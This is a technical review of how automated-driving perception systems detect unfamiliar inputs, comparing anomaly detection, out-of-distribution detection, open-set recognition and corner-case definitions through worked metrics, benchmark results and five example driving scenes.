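# Corner-case detection, anomaly detection, out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition in automated driving

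## Background: perception networks, unfamiliar inputs and detection scores

An automated vehicle observes its surroundings with cameras, radar and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to many thousands of points around the car. Deep neural networks turn these measurements into a description of the scene, such as where the road runs and where other cars and pedestrians are. Engineers train the networks on recordings in which people have labelled what is visible. No collection of recordings contains everything a car will encounter, so the networks will eventually face situations missing from their training data, such as a mattress falling off a truck or fog hiding a street.

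Four overlapping lines of research develop ways to detect such cases while the car is moving. Anomaly detection looks for departures from what counts as normal. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs from a different distribution than the training data. Open-set recognition requires a network to identify the classes it was trained on and mark everything else as unknown. Corner-case detection looks for driving situations that are unusual and matter for safety. Researchers use these terms loosely. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) treats "anomaly" and "corner case" as synonyms. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reserves "anomaly" for rare instances within a known distribution and "OOD" for entirely new categories.

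### What a perception network takes in and gives out

An object detector takes an image and outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The classes come from a list that the developers fixed before training. The detector discards every box whose confidence falls below a threshold, which developers usually set to the value that gives the best performance on familiar test images (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025, *FindMeIfYouCan*). A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel in an image, and a LiDAR segmentation network assigns one to every measured point in a point cloud.

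Cityscapes, a dataset of street images from 50 mostly German cities, is one example of how such a class list is chosen. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, had 5,000 images labelled in fine detail with 30 classes. They then dropped the rarest classes, including caravan and trailer, from the benchmark and kept 19, including road, person, car, fence and sky. Annotators labelled unclear regions "void", and training ignores those regions, so a network is not penalised for anything it outputs there.

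A network of this kind is closed-set: its design assumes that every input belongs to a class on the list. The reason lies in its last step. For each pixel the network computes one number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax probabilities always add up to one, and the pixel gets the class with the highest probability. For example, a network with only three classes might give a pixel on a shopping cart logits of 1 for road, 2 for car and 4 for person. The exponentials are about 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, so "person" wins with 84%. The other 16% is split between road and car, because the network has no class for other objects. Subtracting 3 from every logit would make the evidence for each class much weaker but leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences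 between logits.

Networks can therefore easily give high confidence to inputs that belong to none of their classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its top class an average probability of 91%. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) tested a segmentation network for *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, and it labelled a tiger in a street image "person", also with high confidence.

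Object detectors can also fail by missing the unknown object entirely. They are trained to ignore background, and they may treat an unfamiliar object as part of it. Montoya and colleagues ran a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD100K on a common test set of unfamiliar objects, and it drew no box in 59% of the images. Adding an explicit "background" class does not solve the problem. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) points out that such a class covers only the negative examples in the training data, and nobody can train a detector on classes that are missing from the data. Newer "open-vocabulary" networks accept class names as text, which makes the list of classes easy to extend, but they still need a fixed list when used, according to Reichard, Brasch and colleagues in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025).

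### Semantic and covariate shift

The training data follow a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, and data that resemble them are called in-distribution (ID). In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while the classes stay the same. For example, fog or a scratched lens alters the image of a street that still consists of road, cars and houses. Under semantic shift, $P(Y)$ also changes, because things appear that have no class in the training labels.

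The two are not symmetrical. Since

$$P(X) = \sum_y P(X \mid Y=y)\,P(Y=y),$$

a new class brings new images with it, and a shift in $P(Y)$ normally entails one in $P(X)$. Fog can change $P(X)$ and leave $P(Y)$ alone. A detector that reacts to unfamiliar-looking inputs may thus respond to both shifts without telling them apart. The notation also has a loose end. A street with five hundred pedestrians changes $P(Y)$ too, since "person" becomes far more frequent, but every pedestrian has a class. OOD research speaks of semantic shift only where a new class appears.

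A network should respond differently to covariate shift and semantic shift. In fog, every pixel still has a correct label, which the network should ideally keep predicting. For a shopping cart, no label on the list is correct. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark from general machine learning, accordingly describes the ideal system as one that detects semantic shift and stays robust to covariate shift. Some researchers also want alarms for covariate shift because it often makes networks much less accurate. Yang and colleagues call that goal controversial outside high-risk or privacy-sensitive uses, and driving is a high-risk use.

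### From score to alarm

Nearly all detectors compute an anomaly score that is higher the less familiar the input seems, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. In segmentation, every pixel or LiDAR point gets its own score, so the result is a map of scores.

The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax probability. For the cart pixel above, this gives 0.16, which is low, but a threshold of 0.1 would still separate it from ordinary road pixels if those score around 0.01. Hendrycks and Gimpel based their baseline on the observation that the largest softmax probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for correctly classified ones, even though individual probabilities are poor measures of confidence.

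Choosing the threshold requires examples. In *DriveOSS*, a LiDAR and camera dataset with unknown objects, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous points in the validation recordings, then keep it fixed for the test recordings. It may not catch 95% there, because the test scenes contain different objects in different places.

### Three metrics on ten examples

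Researchers mostly report AUROC, average precision (AP) and FPR95 to compare detectors without committing to one threshold. Ten invented image patches, three of which show something unfamiliar, are enough to compute all three metrics by hand. For each row, the last column gives the precision (the share of alarms that are right) when the threshold is just below that row's score.

| Patch | Score | Unfamiliar? | Precision |
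|---|---|---|---|
| shopping cart | 0.95 | yes | 1/1 |
| cyclist against a low sun | 0.90 | no | 1/2 |
| mattress | 0.80 | yes | 2/3 |
| wet road at dusk | 0.70 | no | 2/4 |
| truck with an odd load | 0.60 | no | 2/5 |
| cardboard box | 0.50 | yes | 3/6 |
| parked car | 0.40 | no | 3/7 |
| pedestrian | 0.30 | no | 3/8 |
| building | 0.20 | no | 3/9 |
| dry road | 0.10 | no | 3/10 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar example scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The three unfamiliar examples and seven familiar ones form 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The cart outscores all seven familiar patches, the mattress six and the box four, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

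Recall is the share of unfamiliar examples caught, and AP averages precision over the levels of recall. Recall rises only at the three unfamiliar rows, so AP is the mean of the precisions at those rows (1/1, 2/3 and 3/6), which is 72%.

FPR95 is the share of familiar examples wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With only three unfamiliar patches, reaching 95% requires catching all three, so the threshold must drop below 0.50. The cyclist, the wet road and the truck are then wrongly flagged, so FPR95 is 3 of 7, or 43%.

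Anomalies on real roads are far rarer than three in ten. Suppose each familiar patch occurs a hundred times with the same score. AUROC and FPR95 do not change, but the precisions at the unfamiliar rows become 1/1, 2/102 and 3/303, and AP falls from 72% to 34%. A method can therefore have a high AUROC and a low AP when anomalies are rare. On the test recordings of Yan and colleagues, a network called LIDO has the best AUROC, 91.7%, but its AP is 4.4%. That AP is still about twelve times better than guessing, judging by another method in the same comparison with an AUROC of 51% and an AP of 0.37%. Averaged over recall, however, the great majority of the points LIDO flags are false alarms.

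Blum and colleagues rejected ROC-based metrics for their benchmark because of this imbalance and ranked methods by AP. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule that AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, for most purposes the same as AP) is the better metric when classes are imbalanced. They prove that AUROC weighs all false positives equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those with high scores. In the ten-patch example, swapping the scores of the cyclist and the mattress, near the top of the ranking, raises AUROC to 18/21 and AP to 83%. Swapping those of the truck and the box raises AUROC by the same amount, but AP only to 76%. For a car, the second swap may matter more, since the box is the object it was closest to missing. That swap lowers FPR95 from 3/7 to 2/7, while the first leaves it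 unchanged. Blum and colleagues also report FPR95 for safety reasons.

A method can have the best AP in a comparison and still do very badly on FPR95. The method with the highest AP in the *DriveOSS* comparison, 12.6%, has an FPR95 of 100%. It ranks some anomalous points very high, but catching 95% of all anomalous points would mean flagging practically every familiar point too.

Readers moving between fields have to check which examples count as positive. Driving benchmarks usually treat the unfamiliar ones as positive. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the predecessor of the benchmark mentioned above, treats the familiar ones as positive, so FPR95 becomes the share of unfamiliar examples accepted as familiar when the threshold keeps 95% of the familiar ones. Keeping all seven familiar patches requires a threshold of 0.90, which also accepts the mattress and the box as familiar.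 The same detector then has an FPR95 of 67% instead of 43%, but its AUROC is unchanged.

None of these numbers includes objects that never receive a score. In the test where the detector drew no box in 59% of the images, AUROC and FPR95 describe only the remaining 41%, so Montoya and colleagues added measures of how many unknown objects a detector finds. Shoeb and colleagues note that pixel counts favor large obstacles, which contribute many more pixels than small ones, so a detector can miss small objects with little effect on its result.

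### Online and offline use

The same score can be used online or offline, a distinction that *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) makes. In online use, a detector in the vehicle warns of a critical situation as it occurs. In offline use, developers run the detector over large amounts of recorded data to select material for training and testing.

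A method that runs online, while the car is driving, has little time to process each frame. Bogdoll and colleagues count a method as online-capable if its developers report it as such or it handles more than ten frames a second. On a single high-end graphics card, LIDO needs 68 milliseconds per LiDAR scan, which is almost fifteen scans a second. A network that combines LiDAR with six cameras needs 180 milliseconds in the same test and would be too slow to reach ten frames a second. False alarms also add up quickly. At ten images a second, one false alarm per hundred images means six a minute, and a car that braked for each would be unusable.

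Offline detection can run overnight and use frames recorded after the event. Developers also don't need a fixed threshold, because they can sort a month of driving by score and look at the top thousand images. If half of these show ordinary streets, the developers lose some working time. They send the useful half to annotators, and a later version of the network may have a class for what was previously unknown.

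### Five scenes

This report uses five scenes to distinguish the four concepts. In each, the car has a segmentation network trained on the 19 Cityscapes classes. The training images show daytime streets in good or medium weather, according to the Cityscapes *Dataset Overview*, and Cordts and colleagues deliberately did not record in heavy rain or snow.

A shopping cart lying in the lane belongs to none of the 19 classes. Carts may have appeared at the edge of some training image, but the network was never trained with a label for them.

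A street from the training data lies in dense fog. Everything on it has a class, and only its appearance has changed.

An ordinary car in good light is unusual only because it is travelling the wrong way in its lane.

A child is standing behind a parked van, completely hidden from the camera. The van is ordinary and "person" is a known class, but the child, who makes the scene unusual, does not appear in the image.

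An unfamiliar statue stands behind a fence, and the road in front is clear. The perception network has a class only for the fence.

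## Anomaly detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as generic problems

Researchers first defined anomaly detection, open-set recognition and OOD detection for statistical samples, photographs of everyday objects and handwritten digits. Automated-driving researchers adopted the definitions later.

### Anomalies and novelties

Anomaly detection is the oldest of these problems. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) traces it to a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that deviates "markedly" from the other members of its sample. The definition doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much counts as marked. The choice of measure matters a good deal for images. A grey sofa on grey asphalt differs little from empty road if a program compares single pixels, but it may differ a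 lot in the features that a neural network computes from them.

In machine learning, developers define "normal" beforehand, usually by collecting examples, and an anomaly detector flags departures from it. Yang and colleagues divide anomaly detection by the kind of shift. Sensory anomaly detection detects covariate shift, where $P'(X) \neq P(X)$ but $P'(Y) = P(Y)$, and the prime marks the anomalies. A camera used to find scratched metal nuts on a production line is an example, since a scratched nut is still a nut. Semantic anomaly detection detects semantic shift, where $P'(Y) \neq P(Y)$. For example, a detector that accepts only hot dogs has to reject steaks and cats.

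Yang and colleagues treat novelty detection and semantic anomaly detection as equivalent and see mainly a difference in attitude. People who look for anomalies suspect an error or fraud, while people who look for novelties want material to learn from. Salehi and colleagues instead distinguish the two by their training data. They use "novelty detection" when all training examples are assumed to be normal, and "anomaly detection" when a few may be abnormal. By that criterion, work with street recordings is anomaly detection, because some training images may well contain an abnormal object, such as a shopping cart at the edge of the frame.

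### Open-set recognition and open-space risk

Face-recognition tests had long used thresholds so that a stranger's face would match nobody, but Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues knew of no formal definition of open-set recognition and wrote one in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). Their example is a classifier trained to recognise dogs, with frogs and birds as the other training examples. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier of the time, separates the dogs from the other animals with a plane, which it places as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. It then classifies everything on the dogs' side as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so a raccoon that falls on that side is also labelled a dog.

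Scheirer and colleagues measure how open a task is by counting classes:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{train}}$ and $N_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of classes in the training and test data, and $N_{\text{target}}$ is the number of classes that the system has to identify. Suppose a network trains on the 19 Cityscapes classes and has to identify all of them. If the test images contain only those classes, openness is $1-\sqrt{38/38}$, or zero. If they also contain the 11 classes that the Cityscapes benchmark leaves out, openness is $1-\sqrt{38/49}$, or 12%. If they contain 1,000 classes in total, openness is 81%.

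The measure ignores how similar the classes are, so an unknown type of van adds as much openness as a sofa. It can also be negative. A system that trains on 19 classes but only has to identify pedestrians, in images containing 30 classes, has an openness of $1-\sqrt{38/31}$, or −11%. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), a survey, calls the definition problematic when the targets are only some of the training classes.

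Open-space risk has had more influence on how people think about the problem. Open space is the part of the feature space that lies far from the training examples. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, and let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains the training examples and the open space $O$. The risk is then

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx},$$

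which is the share of the "dog" territory that lies in open space. Scheirer and colleagues did not fix how far is "far". A later version, which *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes, takes the large ball, removes a small ball of radius $r$ around every training example, and calls the rest open space.

Suppose there is only one feature, the training dogs have values spread densely from 2 to 5, the other animals have values up to 0, the whole range runs from −100 to 100, and $r$ is 1. The SVM puts its boundary at 1, halfway between the groups, and classifies everything from 1 to 100 as a dog. Only the stretch from 1 to 6 is within $r$ of a training dog, so 94 of those 99 units are open and the risk is 95%. Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine adds a second boundary on the far side of the class. With that boundary at 7, the dog region shrinks to 6 units, of which 1 is open,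 and the risk falls to 17%.

A classifier could avoid open-space risk altogether by accepting only near-copies of its training dogs, but then it would reject most new dogs. The formal definition therefore asks for the function that minimises

$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_\varepsilon(f),$$

where $R_\varepsilon$ measures errors on the training data and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets their weight. It also requires an openness above zero, so a valid test has to include classes that the researchers kept out of training. Scheirer and colleagues wrote all this for one class of interest. The version now in use has many: the system has to classify the known classes correctly and detect everything else.

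Earlier classifiers could already decline to answer, but only when an input lay close to the border between two known classes. An image of a raccoon can lie far from any such border, inside the region classified as dog, even though the classifier was never trained on raccoons. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult et al., 2019) stresses that an uncertain input may still belong to a known class, and that a system may classify an unknown input with high confidence.

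### The original question of OOD detection

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data, without referring to classes or open space. They paired this with the question of whether the classifier will get an example wrong, and used the same softmax score for both.

"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" took most of its unfamiliar examples from other datasets. When a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had to tell its own test images from photographs of scenes, the softmax score reached an AUROC of 95%. For a digit classifier shown typeface characters, it reached 85%. Some of the paper's tests would look out of place in the field today. One used a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and counted reviews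 of consumer products as out-of-distribution (AUROC 95%). Product reviews are also positive or negative, so this is covariate shift. Another test trained a network on 15 newsgroup topics and held out 5 as unknown (AUROC 75%), which is how researchers test open-set recognition.

Yang and colleagues later narrowed the question, writing that "distribution" should mean the distribution of labels for most tasks. Under this definition, OOD detection must find inputs that belong to none of the training classes, without making the network worse at recognizing those classes.

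### Four ways to sort the problems

Yang and colleagues place all these problems in one framework, which they call generalized OOD detection. They also include outlier detection, a related task from data mining, and sort the tasks by four criteria.

| Problem | Shift to detect | Known classes | Must the system name them? | Does it have all the data in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | covariate | treated as one | no | no |
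| Semantic anomaly detection, novelty detection | semantic | one or several | no | no |
| Open-set recognition | semantic | several | yes | no |
| OOD detection | mainly semantic | several | usually | no |
| Outlier detection | either | whatever the majority is | no | yes |

The kind of shift is harder to define than the table suggests, because formal definitions differ between papers. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) first defines semantic shift as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ while $P(X)$ stays the same. Taken literally, this means that the same images would get different labels, and a shopping cart would not qualify because it adds new images, which changes $P(X)$. The paper later uses a more workable definition, in which semantic shift concerns only the attributes of an image that determine its class, not those that can vary freely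 without changing it.

The number of known classes affects what a detector can learn from. A network that learns to tell cars from pedestrians acquires features that may also help it detect an unknown object such as a cart. With a single class, the network has nothing to tell apart and can satisfy its training objective by producing the same output for every input. Salehi and colleagues report this failure for Deep SVDD, a well-known one-class method, which maps all inputs, normal or not, to a single point after too many rounds of training.

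For example, a novelty detector trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 needs only to flag 6 to 9 as unknown, while an open-set system must also name the digits 0 to 5 correctly. A car needs an open-set system because it has to locate pedestrians as well as unknown objects. The table includes the word "usually" because some OOD detectors model only how probable an input is and don't name classes.

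Outlier detection has no separate training phase. It searches a whole collection at once for members that differ from the majority, for example to remove mislabelled images from a dataset. Developers can use it on a month of recordings, but a moving car cannot, because the next image has not arrived yet.

### How open-set recognition and OOD detection differ in practice

The rows for open-set recognition and OOD detection are almost identical, and Yang and colleagues say the two fields tackle the same problem. The differences they list are in how researchers build benchmarks, whether methods may train on extra data, and how many kinds of task each field covers.

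Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, while OOD researchers train on one dataset and test on others. Images from another dataset may also differ in camera, resolution and style, and a detector can exploit these differences. Wang and colleagues examined the strongest activations in successive blocks of a network trained on some CIFAR-10 classes. Images of the held-out classes produced activations similar to those of the training classes in the early blocks and differed only in later ones. Photographs of house numbers, from another dataset, already differed in the early blocks, which respond to edges and textures. A good score on a cross-dataset benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can recognise new kinds of objects.

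OOD researchers may train with example outliers from another dataset, a practice called outlier exposure. Open-set research discourages this because its theoretical goal is a guaranteed bound on open-space risk, but it does not rule the practice out entirely. The definition by Scheirer and colleagues includes negative examples from other known classes, and the open-set method OpenGAN uses real unknown images to choose its final model. Salehi and colleagues found the same idea presented as new in different fields, under the names "outlier exposure", "background modeling" and "semi-supervised anomaly detection".

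Yang and colleagues count object detection, time series and images with several labels among the tasks of OOD detection. This difference in breadth seems the weakest, because *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) also cites open-set work on object detection and image segmentation.

### Should a detector flag covariate shift?

"Full-spectrum" benchmarks are based on the view that networks should cope with covariate shift and raise alarms only for new classes. They count covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, so the network has to classify them correctly and an alarm on them is an error. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes such a test, and *T-QPM* (2026) pursues the same two goals for images that change over time. According to Yang and colleagues, full-spectrum tests showed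 that most earlier detectors react to covariate shift rather than to semantic shift.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), a study of medical and industrial images, takes the opposite position because some covariate shifts hide the information that the task depends on. Ink marks on a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, do not change the possible diagnoses, benign and malignant, but such artefacts made the classifier much less accurate. The paper argues that a detector should raise an alarm when an image is badly obscured, since the classifier could then be right only by luck. It also concedes that covariate shifts range from harmless to disabling and that there is no generally accepted line between the two.

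The same range exists on the road, from haze to fog that hides the street. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, which covers both positions, OOD detection should find inputs to which a model cannot or is not meant to generalise. Somebody still has to decide which inputs those are. In fog, that depends on how accurate the network remains, which a car cannot measure without labels.

Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy as a metric for the conflict. It counts a decision as correct if the system accepts an image and classifies it correctly, or flags an unfamiliar image that it would have misclassified. Suppose a network correctly classifies all five clear images and three of five foggy ones. A detector that flags all the foggy images makes 5 + 2 = 7 correct decisions out of 10. One that flags nothing makes 8, and one that flags only the two misclassified images makes 10. A detector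 can therefore be very good at recognising fog and still be of no use. However, the metric weights needless alarms and unnoticed errors equally, which is hardly appropriate for a car.

### The cross-evaluation of 2024

By 2024, surveys had explained how closely OOD detection and open-set recognition are related, but few experiments had compared them. Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the benchmarks of both. For the small benchmarks, they trained ResNet-18 networks, which are older and fairly small image classifiers. The OOD tests used CIFAR-10 as familiar data and six other datasets as unfamiliar data. For the four open-set tests, they held out classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. They averaged the results over five runs.

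They then built a large benchmark around ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and collections of bird, car and aircraft images, and ran it with the bigger ResNet-50. The benchmark tests semantic shift with held-out classes, and covariate shift with corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of known classes. The table gives average AUROC in percent, with the largest logit as the score throughout.

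| Training | Small OOD benchmarks | Small open-set benchmarks | Large benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | 94.4 | 90.3 | 82.7 |
| ARPL+CS, an open-set method | 95.1 | 92.3 | 80.3 |
| Outlier exposure, an OOD method | 98.6 | 93.6 | 78.9 or 71.5 |

On the small benchmarks, training methods that did well at one task generally did well at the other. The open-set method improved OOD detection, and outlier exposure improved open-set recognition while bringing OOD detection close to the maximum. The most reliable scores on both tasks were the largest logit, which came from open-set research, and the energy score, which came from OOD research. One exception was the SEM score, which, when combined with outlier exposure, reached 97.2% on the OOD benchmarks but 32.6% on the open-set ones, far worse than guessing.

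Outlier exposure lost its advantage on the large benchmark, scoring 78.9% with photographs of places as example outliers and 71.5% with the YFCC15M collection, both below ordinary training. Wang and colleagues traced the difference to the choice of outliers. The small benchmarks used 300,000 random images that happened to resemble the unfamiliar test images. The training examples nearest to an unfamiliar test image were among these outliers. On the large benchmark, the nearest examples often were not outliers, and performance dropped as the distance between the example outliers and the real ones grew. The near-perfect results on the small benchmarks thus depended on a chance resemblance, which nobody can count on for unexpected objects on a road.

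Covariate shift was hard to detect even without outlier exposure. On ImageNet-C, which adds artificial noise, blur and weather effects to photographs, ordinary training reached only 67.9%. Some of these corruptions are mild, so part of the difficulty may come from changes that would have little effect on the classifier.

Detection methods may not measure unfamiliarity, even though their performance is correlated across out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many popular detectors measure the classifier's uncertainty, or the distance between an input's features and those of the training data, and that neither is the same as being out-of-distribution. They also argue that larger models, more data and outlier exposure do not remove the mismatch. A similar problem arises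 in open-set recognition when an unknown object so closely resembles a known class that the classifier accepts it with high confidence. The method in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) checks whether there is enough evidence for the particular class the network predicts, as well as whether the score is high enough.

### Vision-language models and the user's list of classes

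Vision-language models changed the definition of OOD. The best known in this research is CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of internet images and their accompanying texts. To classify an image with CLIP, a user supplies a list of class names. The model converts the image and each name into vectors and outputs the name whose vector is most similar to the image's.

A model like CLIP was probably trained on thousands of images of shopping carts, so asking whether a cart is new to it makes little sense. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an input to CLIP as out-of-distribution if it belongs to none of the classes on the user's list, regardless of the training data. A cart is out-of-distribution when the list contains only the 19 Cityscapes class names, but becomes in-distribution once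 the user adds "shopping cart", even though the image and the model are the same.

Miller and colleagues redefined open-set recognition in the same way. They tested six vision-language classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet images, once with all 1,000 class names on the list and once with the correct name removed. Every answer in the second round was therefore wrong and should have had lower confidence. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first round, only 46% to 58% of all accepted answers were correct. The figure for CLIP was 46%, compared with 38% if all of its 31,023 correct first-round answers and 50,000 second-round answers had been accepted. Adding ever more names to the list did not help, because the models then confused the names more often.

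Miyai and colleagues go further and conclude that open-set recognition has merged into OOD detection. Their main reason is that the two fields differed mostly in their benchmarks and no longer do. OOD researchers who work with CLIP now also split ImageNet into known and unknown classes, because telling ImageNet from entirely different datasets had become too easy. To support their conclusion, Miyai and colleagues counted papers that use vision-language models at leading venues up to June 2024 and found 13 on OOD detection, 6 on sensory anomaly detection and none on open-set recognition.

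The argument about benchmarks is convincing, but the count is weaker evidence. It covers only work with vision-language models, and the March 2024 paper by Miller and colleagues studies the same problem under the older name, open-set recognition. Recent papers still use that name. *SmoothOperator* (2026) proposes an open-set method for classes that differ only in fine details. It reports a metric that penalises both rejecting a known class and accepting an unknown one, so the test still includes naming the known classes. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) covers text as well as images and estimates how reliable the decisions of a finished open-set system are. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) applies open-set recognition to recordings of brain activity and notes that it overlaps substantially with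 OOD detection. Separate research communities therefore still work on what have largely become the same problem.

The new definition of OOD is not settled either. *OODBench* (2026) calls category-based definitions inadequate for large vision-language models, because these models' concepts have no clear boundaries and their training data are mostly secret. It instead looks for images of familiar categories that the models handle badly. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tests 37 models and variants for concepts they fail to recognise and finds that such failures are widespread, which makes the definition depend again on what the model knows. OOD can now refer to a cart missing from the user's list, a cart that the model overlooks at dusk, or an object that the model has never learned to recognise, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses.

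### The five scenes under the generic definitions

The table shows which of the five driving scenes should be flagged under each problem's definition, for a network that has the 19 Cityscapes classes and processes one camera image at a time.

| Scene | Sensory anomaly detection | Semantic anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping cart in the lane | no | yes | yes |
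| Familiar street in dense fog | yes | no | disputed |
| Car travelling the wrong way | no | no | no |
| Child hidden behind a van | no | no | no |
| Statue behind a fence | no | yes | yes |

Actual detectors do not separate these cases so cleanly. A sensory detector may well react to the cart, and an open-set system may wrongly mark half the foggy street as unknown. Outlier detection has no column because its result depends on the other recordings in the collection. A foggy morning stands out in a month of summer recordings but hardly stands out in a month of November recordings.

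The wrong-way car is unusual only in its context. The wider literature on anomaly detection calls this a contextual anomaly, a category that Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out of their framework. Whether the car counts as anomalous depends largely on the choice of input $X$. The car is ordinary in a single image, but it can be far from anything in the training data if $X$ is its path over several seconds together with a map of the lanes.

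A detector that relies on the image alone cannot detect the child hidden behind the van. The image is the same with or without the child, so any score computed from it is also the same.

The statue is treated the same as the cart because both lack a class and the definitions do not depend on whether an object is in the car's way.

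## What counts as a corner case in driving

Unlike the statue, the cart is in the driver's way. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) included this difference in what later researchers regard as the first definition of a corner case for automated driving. Rival definitions followed, and several again leave out an object's position. None of the five scenes is a corner case under every definition.

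### A relevant object that the system cannot predict

Bolte and colleagues define a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern automated driving system cannot predict. All three conditions must hold. An aircraft that suddenly enters the image may be unpredictable, but it is rarely relevant to driving. A pedestrian is a relevant object, but one who behaves erratically far from the car and its future path is not in a relevant location.

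Bolte and colleagues include the condition about prediction because they assume a driving system can respond properly to whatever it predicts, however new or critical the situation is. They therefore exclude predictable situations, though they acknowledge that others might call some of them corner cases. "Predict" has a narrow meaning in their detector, which forecasts each video frame from the preceding ones and measures the error. Their relevant objects are the eight Cityscapes classes of things that can move, such as person, car and bicycle.

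Under this definition, the statue is not a corner case because it stands behind a fence. The foggy street is not one either, because fog is not an object, although a cyclist who suddenly emerges from the fog could be. The hidden child becomes a corner case only after stepping into view. The wrong-way car is a relevant object in a relevant location, but if it approaches steadily, a program may predict its next position quite well, so the car may be unpredictable only when it first appears.

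Whether the cart counts as a corner case depends on what "predict" means. Nobody expects a cart in the lane, so it qualifies in the everyday sense. However, it lies still and belongs to none of the eight classes, so the detector would process it only if it were misclassified as something like a car. Bolte and colleagues knew that a segmentation network assigns known classes to unknown objects, and they left this problem to a future anomaly detector for single images.

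### Five levels, from pixel to scenario

Breitenstein and colleagues adopt this definition but sort corner cases by the scale at which something is unusual. They order the levels by how hard detection should be in theory, with the pixel level as the easiest. A scene is a snapshot of traffic, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes.

| Level | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | local outlier: a few pixels are wrong | a leaf on the windscreen |
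| Pixel | global outlier: many pixels are wrong | glare at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | domain shift: the surroundings look different | piles of snow along city streets |
| Object | single-point anomaly: an unfamiliar thing | a bear in a residential street |
| Scene | contextual anomaly: a known thing in an unusual place | a tree that a storm has blown onto the street |
| Scene | collective anomaly: known things in unusual numbers | a demonstration |
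| Scenario | risky: seen before, could end in a collision | overtaking a cyclist |
| Scenario | novel: not seen before, no added danger | joining a motorway for the first time |
| Scenario | anomalous: not seen before, very dangerous | a person stepping out from behind a construction trailer |

All five scenes fit into the levels. The cart is an object-level case, and the fog is a domain-level case. The wrong-way car is a scene-level case if a single image shows that it is in the wrong lane, and a scenario-level case if its direction becomes clear only over several frames. The statue is an object-level case because that level covers unfamiliar things whether or not they are in the car's way, so it counts as a corner case under the levels even though it falls outside the definition that Breitenstein and colleagues adopt.

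The child behind the van resembles the person behind the trailer, except that the child has not stepped out yet. In *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) discuss three successive pictures of a pedestrian crossing a street, who is hidden in the second. They classify the sequence as a risky scenario and suggest a description that still lists the hidden pedestrian as present but not visible. This works because the pedestrian was visible in the first picture. The child has not been seen at all, so a car could only act on the general knowledge that children sometimes stand behind vans.

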